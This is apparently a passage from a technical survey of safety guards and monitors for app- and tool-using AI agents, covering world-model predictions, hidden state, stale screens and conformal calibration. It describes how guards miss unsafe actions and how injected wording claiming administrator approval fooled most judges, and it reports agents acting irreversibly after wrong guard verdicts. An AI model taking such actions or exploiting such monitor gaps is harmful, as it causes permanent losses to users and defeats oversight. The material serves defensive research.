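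The study concludes from the persistent gains that agents do not faithfully use the predictions' content. This holds for the explanations, but the changes left the verdict on each action intact, so the guard could still block actions it had judged risky. A fairer reading is that the blocking provided much of the safety and the explanations mostly helped the agent find another way to finish. A guard meant only to protect against irreversible actions could refuse them without explaining why, though its users would get less done.

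One test reversed the guard's verdicts, so that it allowed actions it had judged risky and blocked those it had judged safe. The Gemini agent then scored 100 for safety, but only because it got almost nothing done; its task completion score was 4.7.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the predictions with real outcomes. They ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, checked the result against the safety rules and gave the guard this evidence. Compared with using predictions, the safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 for Gemini but hardly changed for Qwen (85.1 to 84.7) or GLM (74.5 to 73.8), and violations remained with all three.

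The one-step proof for apps rules out violations when its conditions hold. The sandbox supplies the exact outcome, so the remaining violations probably have causes other than prediction error. The guard checks only actions that the set-up makes eligible, and its safety checks may not cover everything the final evaluation penalises. Better world models would not fix either problem.

In one recorded run, a wrong verdict from the world model encouraged the agent to proceed. The agent had prepared a compliance report, correctly recognised that filing it was irreversible, and consulted the world model first. The world model reported no violations and a risk of zero. The agent took this as confirmation and filed the report, and the evaluation then recorded a breach of an access rule.

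In another run, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip first. It had not checked whether this was possible, and when the agent tried, the simulation offered no way to do it. The agent then proposed pouring again. This time the world model gave the action a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the guard allowed it even though the strip was still live.

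### The guards beside safe MPC

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter would not have approved the water based on an untested suggestion. The table compares the filter's main requirements with what each guard provides.

| Guard | Horizon | Terminal safe set | Backup plan | Bound on prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive safety filter | N simulated steps | Required | Found before approval | Required, and built into the limits |
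| SafePred | Next screen, plus a verbal judgement of later effects | None | None; the agent replans after a rejection | None |
| SeerGuard | One step | None | None; the task ends | None |
| SafeMCP | Next state, plus the tools that would be dangerous there | Unsafe set defined in theory, but not calculated | None; the agent chooses among the remaining tools | None |
| Vanguard | Summary of the rest of the run | None | None; the guard blocks the action | None |
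| DreamGuard | Next state, plus a score for growing risk | None | None; the guard holds or blocks the action | None; its thresholds limit only false alarms |

ReGuard, which has a trained fallback policy, comes closer to the filter than any of these, but it also lacks an error bound.

The missing backup plan makes no difference for actions that are safe on their own, such as opening a menu, but it matters for the free trial that charges $120 after a week. SeerGuard would predict the page that appears after the tap, and would detect the charge only if the page or the button mentioned it. SafePred or Vanguard might well predict the charge. But neither checks for a way to cancel, so neither would systematically distinguish a trial that the agent can cancel in three taps from one that requires a phone call to cancel.

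SafePred could add such a check without new training. When its long-term prediction mentions a future loss, the guard could ask the agent for the steps that would prevent it, predict the result of each step, and approve the trial only if the last predicted result shows nothing owed. For the trial with online cancellation, this would take four predictions instead of one.

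## What the screen does not show, and what changes after the check

Those four predictions would still start from a screenshot. Safe MPC assumes the filter receives the full current state. That is nearly true for a vehicle, whose sensors measure its position and speed, but a GUI agent sees only a picture of an app that keeps most of its data on servers. The picture is also several seconds old by the time the agent taps. Even a guard with a perfect world model can approve a harmful action, because the model starts from the wrong state.

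### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two problems. In an estimation gap, the current observation doesn't reveal whether the system is already breaking a limit. In a prediction gap, the failure is visible once it happens but can't be reliably predicted from earlier observations.

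Deleting a photo on a phone can involve an estimation gap. If the phone syncs deletions to the cloud, the cloud copy is deleted too; otherwise it stays. The "Delete photo?" dialog looks the same with and without sync, and the album shows one fewer photo afterwards in both cases, so the agent can't tell from the screen whether the loss is permanent, even after the tap.

Clicking "Buy now" can involve a prediction gap. Suppose the user's limit is $50 and a jacket costs $47, but the saved address is abroad and delivery adds $15. Nothing on the product page shows that the order will exceed the limit, but the failure is obvious afterwards because the receipt shows $62.

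Kim and colleagues tested both gaps with a robot arm. In the first test, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. A filter that used colour and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one that used only colour images failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

Surprisingly, the colour-only filter usually intervened well before the limit. But it then switched to a fallback policy that left the pan on the hotplate, because its world model had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. A guard for apps could fail the same way if it stopped the agent at a risky dialog and then tapped the wrong button.

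In the second test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. With colour images alone, the world model predicted a less than 20 per cent chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake once in 50 trials.

To measure how much an observation reveals about safety, Kim and colleagues use mutual information:

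I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe", X is the observation, and H measures uncertainty. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. They estimated this share at 0.22 for colour images of the wax and 0.80 for infrared images. A classifier that used the colour images was nevertheless right 87 per cent of the time, mostly because the wax was usually at a safe temperature.

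Colour images scored 0.96 for the rice because a spill is easy to see. The measure therefore detects estimation gaps but not prediction gaps. Finding prediction gaps requires comparing forecasts with what happened next.

Both problems have partial remedies that don't need an extra sensor during use. For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Because it still couldn't measure the temperature directly, it lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera did.

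For the rice, the researchers made the filter more cautious by lowering the predicted risk at which it stepped in. The arm then poured from a full bottle in only 14 per cent of trials, with or without the touch sensor. From an empty bottle, where pouring was safe, it poured in 60 per cent of trials with the sensor but 18 per cent without it, so the filter without the sensor blocked most of the harmless pours.

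### Why a better filter would not help

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves that some errors of this kind are unavoidable. Let g(s) be what the guard observes in state s, and let r(g(s), a) be its decision about action a.

**Claim.** Suppose states s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation, g(s₁) = g(s₂), but action a is safe in s₁ and unsafe in s₂. Then any guard that decides from the observation and the action alone is wrong in at least one of the two states.

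**Proof.** The guard receives the same input in both states, so r(g(s₁), a) = r(g(s₂), a). If it accepts a, it misses an unsafe action in s₂. If it rejects a, it raises a false alarm in s₁. ∎

In the photo example, s₁ is the phone that keeps the cloud copy and s₂ is the phone that erases it. Deciding at random doesn't help either. If the guard rejects the tap with probability q, it does so in both states, so the chance of a false alarm in s₁ is q and the chance of a miss in s₂ is 1 − q. These always add up to 1, even with a larger model or a longer horizon. However, the observation includes everything the guard remembers, so the guard can use a settings page it read two minutes ago to tell the two states apart.

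World models usually use an encoder to compress the observation into a list of numbers, called a latent, which can lose more information. If two states have the same latent, the same proof applies. A second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but not information that was never on the screen.

### Measuring the overlap

Mootz and colleagues measure how many false alarms a latent makes unavoidable by grouping recorded actions into cells of similar actions taken from similar latents. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and rejects every recorded unsafe action must also reject these safe actions, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can reject.

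For example, 100 recorded deletions might all begin with the same dialog, but 80 leave a cloud copy and 20 do not. All 100 fall into one cell, so the overlap is 100 per cent. If the guard also records the sync setting, the two groups fall into separate cells and the overlap drops to zero. App developers could calculate the overlap quite easily, because recorded dialogs often match word for word, whereas camera images rarely match exactly.

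Mootz and colleagues tested three latent representations in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. Each filter received camera images and the ball's position and speed, and braked the ball whenever it rejected an action. They set every filter to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions. The table gives percentages.

| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions rejected | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger |
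|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 96–97 | 30 | 15 |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96 | 32 | 12 |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46 | 16 | 3 |

The block was visible in the images, but the world model's latent did not encode it. In all 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter on this latent made the same decision for both scenes. With the separate encoder, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, the same share as without a filter. With the other two latents, it reached 39 and 32 per cent. However, 6 per cent of runs with the separate encoder ended against a wall, compared with 1 per cent or fewer with the other two.

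The last column of the table is a reason not to judge a guard only by its average miss rate. The filter on the world model's own latent met its 2 per cent target overall but missed about 15 per cent of the dangers that came from the block. A guard for apps could similarly have a low overall miss rate and still miss most of the deletions that sync makes permanent.

The overlap depends on cell size. When Mootz and colleagues doubled the number of latent cells, the overlap fell to about 85 per cent for the world model's latent and 37 per cent for the separate encoder's. It is therefore better for ranking latents than for predicting a false alarm rate. The ranking supports training a guard's safety prediction separately from a model that reproduces whole screens, but it comes from a single simulated maze.

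### Predictions outside the training data

Even when the screen shows everything relevant, the prediction can be wrong because the world model was not trained on similar cases. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) found that these errors can make unsafe outcomes look safe. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car, with no examples of the car entering a forbidden area. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place.

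Generative models tend to produce scenes like those in their training data, even when the situation is new. A model trained without any recordings of account closures might predict that closing an account leads to an ordinary settings page with the message "Changes saved". Recordings of sensitive operations are rare, so these operations are the most likely to be missing from the training data of a guard's model.

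The predicted screen usually looks normal, so checking whether it looks strange doesn't help. In one test by Seo and colleagues, a filter based on unfamiliar predicted states detected 56 per cent of the unsafe states, while one based on unfamiliar combinations of state and action detected 87 per cent.

Their own method recognised 95 per cent. It trains several small models to predict the next latent and measures how much they disagree, u. The filter treats a step as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold ε, using the margin

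min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ℓ(z) is negative in known failures and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the filter predicts a known failure or if it can't trust the prediction. The fallback policy uses the same margin, so it also avoids unfamiliar situations.

In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, 30 per cent with an ordinary filter and 20 per cent with the uncertainty-aware one. The uncertainty-aware filter intervened about five times as often as the ordinary one, and the share of unfinished runs rose from 1 to 8 per cent. These increases seem acceptable when the failures are permanent.

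Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the whole system, and they warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. In the delete dialog, for example, the models may agree because they were trained on thousands of deletions, even though the screen doesn't show whether sync is on. Disagreement between the models is a sign that they lack experience, so it doesn't reveal when information is missing from the screen.

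### Acting on a partial list

Search results may also show an agent only part of the state. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the airline has two customers with that name. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 16 tasks of this kind and varied what the search returned. The agents called tools by name, but a phone screen that shows only the first result creates the same problem. The table shows the percentage of runs in which agents took the irreversible action.

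| Search result | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match exists and is shown | 80 | 96–100 |
| Two exist, only the first is shown | 79 | 93–100 |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| One is shown with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both are shown | 20 | 0 |

When the screen showed only the first match, even the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) nearly always acted. They could hardly have done otherwise. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup gives the same results in two situations, any agent is equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question. Showing a count of two matches lets an agent tell the situations apart. With that count on the screen, the newest models opened the second record every time and never cancelled anything, while the earlier models still acted in about half of their runs.

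Zhao and colleagues modified a customer-service benchmark by adding a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request. The benchmark's lookup returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

Showing every match cut changes to the wrong account from about 12 to 5 per cent of conversations, averaged over both orderings of the customers. The agent still revealed the other customer's data in 30 to 39 per cent of conversations, compared with about 46 per cent when the lookup returned only the first match. The best results came from a lookup that withheld both accounts until the user gave a street address that matched one of them. By design, it keeps a truthful user who knows the address out of the wrong account.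 With this lookup, the agents completed 66.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 66.0 per cent when there was only one matching customer.

A guard should therefore treat "this is the only match" as unknown until it has reached the end of the list or has a reliable count. Many lookups provide neither. Zhao and colleagues surveyed tools that developers have published for agents and found that, among tools that cap their results, about two in five give no sign that more exist.

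Stating the user's assumptions can also help. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder or close an account, assuming it had nothing attached, but a count in the search result showed one item. Agents went ahead in 67 per cent of runs when the request didn't mention this assumption, and in 28 per cent when it did, for example by adding "It is empty". An agent or a guard can check a stated assumption against the record.

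### Getting the missing information

A guard can often see more by reading the app's data directly, which can prevent some simple errors. The accessibility tree or a web page's code may list off-screen items, a link's real destination or a field's exact value. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that worked from screenshots and gave up on a task because the table column it needed was visible only after scrolling sideways. It also describes a desktop agent whose own status window covered WhatsApp's send button, so its click landed on that window and the message never went out. A guard that knew which window would receive the click could have caught this.

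Page code can leave out relevant facts too. The code for "Delete photo?" may contain nothing about sync. Apps could supply such facts, as they do for VeriSafe Agent. For example, an app could report that a deletion is permanent and that no other copies exist.

The agent can also check the settings page before it taps "Delete". This takes a few harmless taps and distinguishes two states that look the same in the dialog. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter never plans such a step because it assumes the state is known.

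Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act on an assumption only if it has seen that the assumption holds, the user has confirmed it, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while someone can still undo the action. The last option is unavailable for irreversible actions, so the agent should check the assumption itself if a read-only step can settle it, and otherwise ask the user.

Asking helps only if the answer distinguishes between the possibilities. In the customer-service test, the two newest models made 14 changes after questioning whether they had the right account. Ten of these followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that fitted only one. Likewise, a user who doesn't know whether sync is on can't settle the question about the photo, so the guard should ask whether losing every copy would be acceptable.

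### When the page changes after the check

Looking things up takes time, so the guard's information may be out of date when the agent acts. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between the screenshot and the click in ten desktop tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

If a page changes at random about once a minute, the chance of a change within 6.51 seconds is 1 − e^(−6.51/60), or about 10 per cent. A guard raises this chance because its check also takes time. SeerGuard's check adds 1.7 seconds, which brings the chance to about 13 per cent.

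Sometimes the screenshot is already out of date when it is taken. Shao and colleagues found agents whose tools reported success before the system had finished redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot showed the state before the action. An agent that still sees an unpaid order may well tap "Pay" again. They confirmed 335 failures of various kinds in 40 open-source agents, 119 of which caused wrong behaviour without a crash or error message. These counts are weak evidence of how often failures occur in normal use, because the researchers started from 99 confirmed defects and searched the other programs for the same mistakes.

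Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, group the changes that matter into three kinds:

- **Layout.** A late-loading banner moves or covers a button, so the click lands on something else.
- **Data.** The button stays in place but the facts behind it change, as when a ticket goes from $500 to $700 and the user's limit is $600.
- **Expiry.** A one-time code or a session stops being valid.

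Researchers tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. Three withstood every layout change because they clicked on named page elements instead of screen coordinates. If the intended element had moved, the click still reached it, and if it was gone, the click usually failed without harm. But all ten agents failed every test involving changed data or expiry. Changed data is probably the worst of these problems for a guard against irreversible actions, because the guard may have predicted the purchase correctly and compared it with the right limit, but used the old price.

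In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied what an agent should do when the screen changes while the agent is still deciding. In one task, the agent had to click a moving balloon. The table gives successes out of 100 for three strategies.

| Balloon speed | Keep the planned click | Run the model again | Update only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
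| 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Running the model again added as much as 6.1 seconds in these tests, during which the balloon kept moving. Updating the balloon's position took about a thousandth of a second. In another task, a trading signal reversed, which made the planned action itself wrong. New coordinates could not fix that, so the agent had to decide again. Chen and Wang wrote their quick updates for particular tasks, so a general agent would need a way to work out which details to refresh.

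A guard can use the same distinction if it approves an action on a named target, such as "archive this message", instead of a click at certain coordinates. The approval then still holds if the button has only moved, and the software can update the click, but the guard has to check again if the price or the recipient has changed. To tell these cases apart, the guard must record which facts its approval relied on.

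### Rechecking just before the click

Jiang and colleagues' defence monitors a page's structure, text and layout for changes while the agent is deciding. Immediately before the click, it checks for recorded changes and, if it finds any, cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added the defence to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The changes caused an error in every case without the defence and in none with it. Warning the agent in its prompt about changing pages made no difference. The defence adds less than 0.05 seconds per step and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. On a page that changes once a minute, this would reduce the chance of an unnoticed change from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

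The test counted wrong actions but not how many tasks the agent finished. Cancelling the submission of an expired code prevents an error but doesn't log the user in. Advertisements also make many pages change constantly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause unnecessary interruptions but don't report how often it does so on ordinary websites. Comparing only the facts behind the approval, such as the target, the amount and the recipient, should cause fewer false alarms.

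A recheck can't detect a change that never reaches the screen or the page. Xu found that comparing screenshots just before the click misses changes that leave no visible trace. For example, a shop's server may already have a new price while the browser still shows the old one. The recheck gets the same input whether or not the price has changed, so, like the original check, it can't distinguish the two cases.

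### Letting the app enforce the conditions

The remaining option is for the app to check the conditions at the moment it carries out the action. The agent might submit an order with the condition that the total, including delivery, is at most $50. If the total is higher, the shop refuses the order.

This removes both the hidden state and the delay from the proof. Let C be a set of states in which action a is safe, so that f(s, a) lies in the safety set X for every s in C. The app carries out a only if its state at that moment is in C, in which case the next state is in X. Otherwise the app does nothing, and the state stays in X as long as waiting is safe. The guard has to choose C correctly, but it doesn't need to know whether the current state is in C. For the photo, the condition would be that a copy remains after the deletion, which the photo service can check even though the guard can't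 tell from the dialog.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could support such conditions. An agent would send a click with the expected identity or position of its target, and the browser would carry out the click only if the target still matched. Alternatively, the browser could briefly freeze the relevant part of the page. Either would close the 0.13-second gap. But a browser can only enforce conditions on what it has received, so the shop's server would have to enforce the price.

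Some systems already work this way. A limit order to buy shares goes through only at the stated price or lower. On the web, a program can ask a server to accept an edit only if nobody has changed the document since the program last read it. Ordinary buttons don't accept such conditions, so an agent that can only tap and type usually can't attach any. For now, where a service offers a programming interface that accepts conditions, a guard could use it for the final step. Even then, the service enforces only the conditions it receives, so an order conditioned only on price could still go through at $48 to the wrong address.

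## What statistical calibration can guarantee

Few apps accept such conditions, so a guard usually has to rely on a prediction that may be wrong. Constraint tightening can't compensate for the error because there is no useful measure of distance between screens. Without such a measure, conformal calibration can still limit how often the guard misses an unsafe action. It needs a score for how dangerous each action looks and a set of actions that people have already labelled unsafe.

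### From scores to a threshold

Suppose a model gives every proposed action a danger score between 0 and 1, and the guard rejects any action that scores at or above a threshold τ. To choose τ, engineers score n unsafe actions that the model did not train on. If they can accept a miss rate of δ, they calculate δ(n + 1), round it down to a whole number k, and set τ to the k-th lowest score.

With 19 unsafe actions and δ = 10 per cent, k is 2. If the three lowest scores are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.38, the threshold is the second of these, 0.31.

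A twentieth unsafe action arrives from the same source. If nothing sets it apart from the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The guard misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10 per cent. In general, the probability of a miss is k/(n + 1), which is never more than δ.

This argument doesn't depend on the model being accurate. If the model scored actions at random, the limit on misses would be the same, but the guard would reject about 90 per cent of safe actions.

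Kim and colleagues used this method to make their rice-pouring robot more cautious. They calibrated on 50 spills with a target miss rate of 12 per cent. The actual rate was 14 per cent, a difference well within chance. To meet the target, the filter had to intervene at a predicted risk of 2 per cent when it had only a camera, but could wait until 24 per cent with a touch sensor.

### The theorem

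Mootz and colleagues combine the threshold with a backup policy. In their theorem, an action is unsafe if it leads out of the recoverable set (the states from which the backup policy works), even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

**Theorem.** Suppose that:

- the system starts in the recoverable set
- engineers fixed the encoder and the score before they saw the n unsafe calibration actions
- the scores of those actions and of a new unsafe action are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely
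- n ≥ 1/δ − 1

Then the guard accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most δ. Suppose also that the system is deterministic, the backup policy depends only on the state, and once the system is in the terminal safe set, this policy keeps it there without failure. If the guard applies the backup policy after every rejection, the system leaves the recoverable set in the next step with probability at most δ.

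The second part holds because the backup policy stays in the recoverable set, as in Bastani's shield, so the agent can leave that set only through an accepted unsafe action. If a free trial is already running and the website offers no way to cancel it, the agent is already outside the set, and no threshold on its next tap can bring it back.

Engineers can easily break the fixed-score condition by accident. If they improve the guard's prompt after looking at the calibration actions it missed, they need new actions to calibrate it again.

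### How many unsafe examples a guard needs

The condition n ≥ 1/δ − 1 requires 99 unsafe examples for a miss rate of 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent. MobileRisk has 102 unsafe cases, so it could support a miss rate of 1/103 at best, or about 1 per cent. Engineers would have to use nearly all of the unsafe cases for calibration, leaving almost none for testing, and the threshold would be the lowest score among those cases. A single unsafe case that looked harmless could make the guard reject almost everything.

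With fewer calibration examples than the minimum, the only rule that meets the target is to reject every action. Ray had this problem with 35 descriptions of attackers' goals, split in half for calibration and testing. A 5 per cent target requires 19 calibration examples, but each half had only 17 or 18, so all 23 models tested as judges had to block everything. With a 10 per cent target, one judge missed only 1 per cent of the attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless requests.

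The examples also have to be separate cases. Twenty risky taps from one recording are too alike to count as twenty examples. Mootz and colleagues took one unsafe action from each of 598 runs. A language model can't invent the missing examples, as one did for some of SeerGuard's training data, because the limit would then apply to invented actions.

### What the average hides

The probability δ is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new actions, so a particular guard can miss more unsafe actions than its target allows. With 99 examples and a 1 per cent target, the threshold is the lowest score in the set. The guard's true miss rate exceeds 1 per cent if none of the 99 examples belongs to the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of all unsafe actions, which has a probability of 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 per cent. The probability that the true miss rate exceeds 3 per cent is 5 per cent.

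Engineers need 299 examples to be 95 per cent confident that this particular guard misses at most 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it misses at most 0.1 per cent.

The average also covers different kinds of action, so one of the maze filters could meet its target and still miss many of the dangers that came from the block. In an app, if permanent deletions make up 5 per cent of unsafe actions, a guard that misses 1 per cent of unsafe actions overall could miss a fifth of the deletions.

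*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this among agents that call tools. It examines ways to stop attackers from changing sensitive fields, such as the recipient of a payment. One method, meant to limit violations to 10 per cent of all fields, kept the overall rate at 2.9 per cent but let through every attacked field that set a recipient or other target.

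They solve this with a separate threshold for each kind of field, but each kind then needs enough examples of its own. Even after combining the data from six models, they had only about 91 fields containing passwords or other credentials. That was enough to support a limit of about 3 per cent, but they wanted 1 per cent. A guard with separate thresholds for payments, deletions, messages and account changes would have the same problem.

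This limit applies to single steps, so the risk of a miss grows over a run. With 100 independent unsafe proposals and a 1 per cent miss rate, the chance of at least one miss is 63 per cent. Ray therefore divides the permitted risk by the number of steps. To keep the risk at 1 per cent over 20 unsafe proposals, the guard needs a miss rate of 0.05 per cent, which requires 1,999 examples. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, but each run then counts as only one example.

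### Updated apps and hostile pages

Exchangeability fails when new unsafe actions differ from the calibration examples. Rahman and colleagues limit the damage with a standard formula:

miss rate ≤ δ + TV(P, Q),

where P is the old distribution of unsafe actions, Q is the new one, and TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If an app update replaces 5 per cent of unsafe actions with ones the guard has never seen, a limit of 1 per cent can rise to 6 per cent. Fresh calibration removes the extra term, but it requires another 99 unsafe examples from the updated app. In practice nobody knows TV, so the formula is mainly a reason to recalibrate.

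The guard can also cause such a shift, because an agent may propose a different action after a rejection. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a guard. A strict guard stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only with the guard. For a more lenient guard, the numbers were 29 and 22. Calibrating on recordings of an unguarded agent would therefore miss some of what the guarded agent does.

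An attacker who controls a page can choose wording that makes a dangerous action score low. Ray added a short statement that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. A guard can still offer a guarantee if engineers can put an upper bound on how much any attack of a given size raises the miss rate, and lower the target by that amount. But they can't lower a 1 per cent target by 20 points.

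### Adjusting the margin during use

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) avoids assuming exchangeability for part of its method by adjusting the guard while a robot is running. After each step, the method measures the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the real observation. Recent distances determine a radius around the next prediction. The guard searches for the most dangerous state within that radius and intervenes if that state's safety value is too low.

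The rule for adjusting the radius, called adaptive conformal inference, is

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where α is the share of errors that may exceed the radius, err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded it and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The radius covers a share 1 − α_t of past errors. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, as in Cao and Bansal's tests, an error outside the radius lowers α_t by 0.04, which widens the next radius. An error inside it raises α_t by 0.01. The two balance when one error in five falls outside.

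In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. Disagreement between several models, which Seo and colleagues use as a warning sign, stayed low because all the models were wrong in the same way. But the measured prediction error rose sharply, and Cao and Bansal's method steered the car away from an obstacle in time.

They also tested the method in 480 runs with a real robot arm, using recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, the method prevented twice as many failed throws as the next best method. In a simulated task with changed timing or delayed images, the method by Seo and colleagues had fewer failures but often left the task unfinished.

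Without a cap on the radius, adaptive conformal inference guarantees that the average of err_t over T steps differs from α by at most

(max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT).

With the values above, this is 17/T. After 1,000 steps, at most 21.7 per cent of errors will have exceeded the radius. During the first 21 steps, every error could exceed it without violating the guarantee, and many phone tasks take no more steps than that. In practice, Cao and Bansal cap the radius, which weakens the guarantee further and reintroduces the assumption of exchangeability. They acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

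An average error rate over time is a poor fit for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent takes 999 harmless steps and then empties the trash, permanently deleting the user's photos. If the guard errs only on that last step, its error rate is just 0.1 per cent. The method would then widen its radius, which could help prevent later deletions but would not recover the photos.

Even so, the same measurement could help before the dangerous step. If the world model mispredicts the account page and then the settings page, the guard has good reason to distrust the model's prediction for "Close account" and ask the user. An attacker could defeat this check by making the first pages predictable.

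### Calibrated guards on screens

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal calibration to phone agents. Its guard scores each proposed action against the user's original request and allows it if the score is below the threshold. For the other actions, a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user or make the agent reconsider.

The guarantee limits the share of all steps that are both harmful and executed, which is much weaker than limiting the share of unsafe steps that the guard misses. If 5 steps in 1,000 are unsafe, a guard with a limit of 1 per cent could let everything through, because at most 0.5 per cent of steps can be both harmful and executed. To miss at most 1 per cent of the unsafe steps, the guard would need a limit of 0.005 per cent, which takes 19,999 labelled steps to calibrate.

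With a limit of 5 per cent, the threshold alone let through harmful actions in 2.42 per cent of 1,075 test steps. Adding the second model raised this rate to 5.67 per cent, above the limit, and raised the share of steps executed from 89.95 to 93.30 per cent. These rates suggest that nearly all the extra steps were harmful. The conformal guarantee covers only the threshold, so a model that can overrule a rejection needs its own calibration.

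Feng and colleagues also give more weight to calibration examples from apps that people use often. This can correct for a user who opens a banking app more than the test users did, but it can't help with an app that has no calibration examples.

*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) calibrates clicks instead of outcomes. The method samples a model's answer to where to click ten times and measures how widely the answers spread. A threshold on this spread limits the share of wrong clicks among those the system accepts. In one published result, the limit is 34 per cent, which would be far too high for a payment button. A correct click can also be harmful if the agent should not have chosen that button.

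A third approach would calibrate the list of possible outcomes that a guard checks, rather than a safety margin. *SafeCommit* (2026) does this for agents that rely on stored memories. It lists enough possible situations to include the real one with probability at least 1 − α, and it lets the agent act only if the action is acceptable in all of them. The probability of an unsafe action is then at most α. This determines how long the list must be, but a poor model will need such a long list that the guard rarely allows any action. Like CORA's limit, α applies across all decisions, most of which are harmless anyway.

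### False alarms when danger is rare

The benchmark that Yu and colleagues used for SeerGuard, like some other safety datasets, contains a far higher proportion of unsafe cases than ordinary use does. Half of MobileRisk's cases are unsafe, and Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, deliberately built a robot dataset in which 88.6 per cent of runs contain a violation. Such high proportions give researchers enough failures to study, but they make alarms look more reliable than they would be on a user's phone.

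Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are unsafe. A guard detects 80 per cent of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of safe ones. It catches 4 unsafe actions, misses 1 and raises about 45 false alarms, so only 4 of its 49 alarms, or about one in twelve, are correct. If a typical task takes 20 actions, the user sees roughly one alarm per task.

The detection rate in this example is close to that of SeerGuard's model on MobileRisk, but the false alarm rate is much lower than SeerGuard's 40 per cent. CORA recognised 78 of the 102 unsafe MobileRisk cases and wrongly flagged 55 of the 102 safe ones. At those rates, if 5 of 1,000 tasks were unsafe, CORA would raise about 4 correct alarms and 537 false ones.

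Lowering the target miss rate makes this worse. Mootz and colleagues measured the percentage of safe actions that their maze filters rejected at different targets:

| Target miss rate | World model's own latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 19.5 | 11.4 |
| 1% | 40.2 | 20.5 |
| 0.2% | 66.8 | 28.0 |

Engineers can calibrate for false alarms instead. *ConformalGuard* (2026) does this for phishing detection by setting its thresholds from legitimate cases. Such cases are easy to collect, and 999 harmless actions would be enough to limit false alarms to 0.1 per cent. But this does not limit missed harmful actions, which matter more when the harm is permanent.

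A better way to reduce false alarms is to have the guard check only actions that might be irreversible. Suppose a simple first stage selects 50 of the 1,000 actions, including any that might pay, send, submit or delete something. The table shows the results under different assumptions about the guard.

| What the guard checks | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
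| All 1,000 actions | 4 | 1 | 45 | 8% |
| 50 actions, including all 5 unsafe ones | 4 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The same 50, with 20% false alarms | 4 | 1 | 9 | 31% |
| 50 actions, including only 4 unsafe ones | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 61% |

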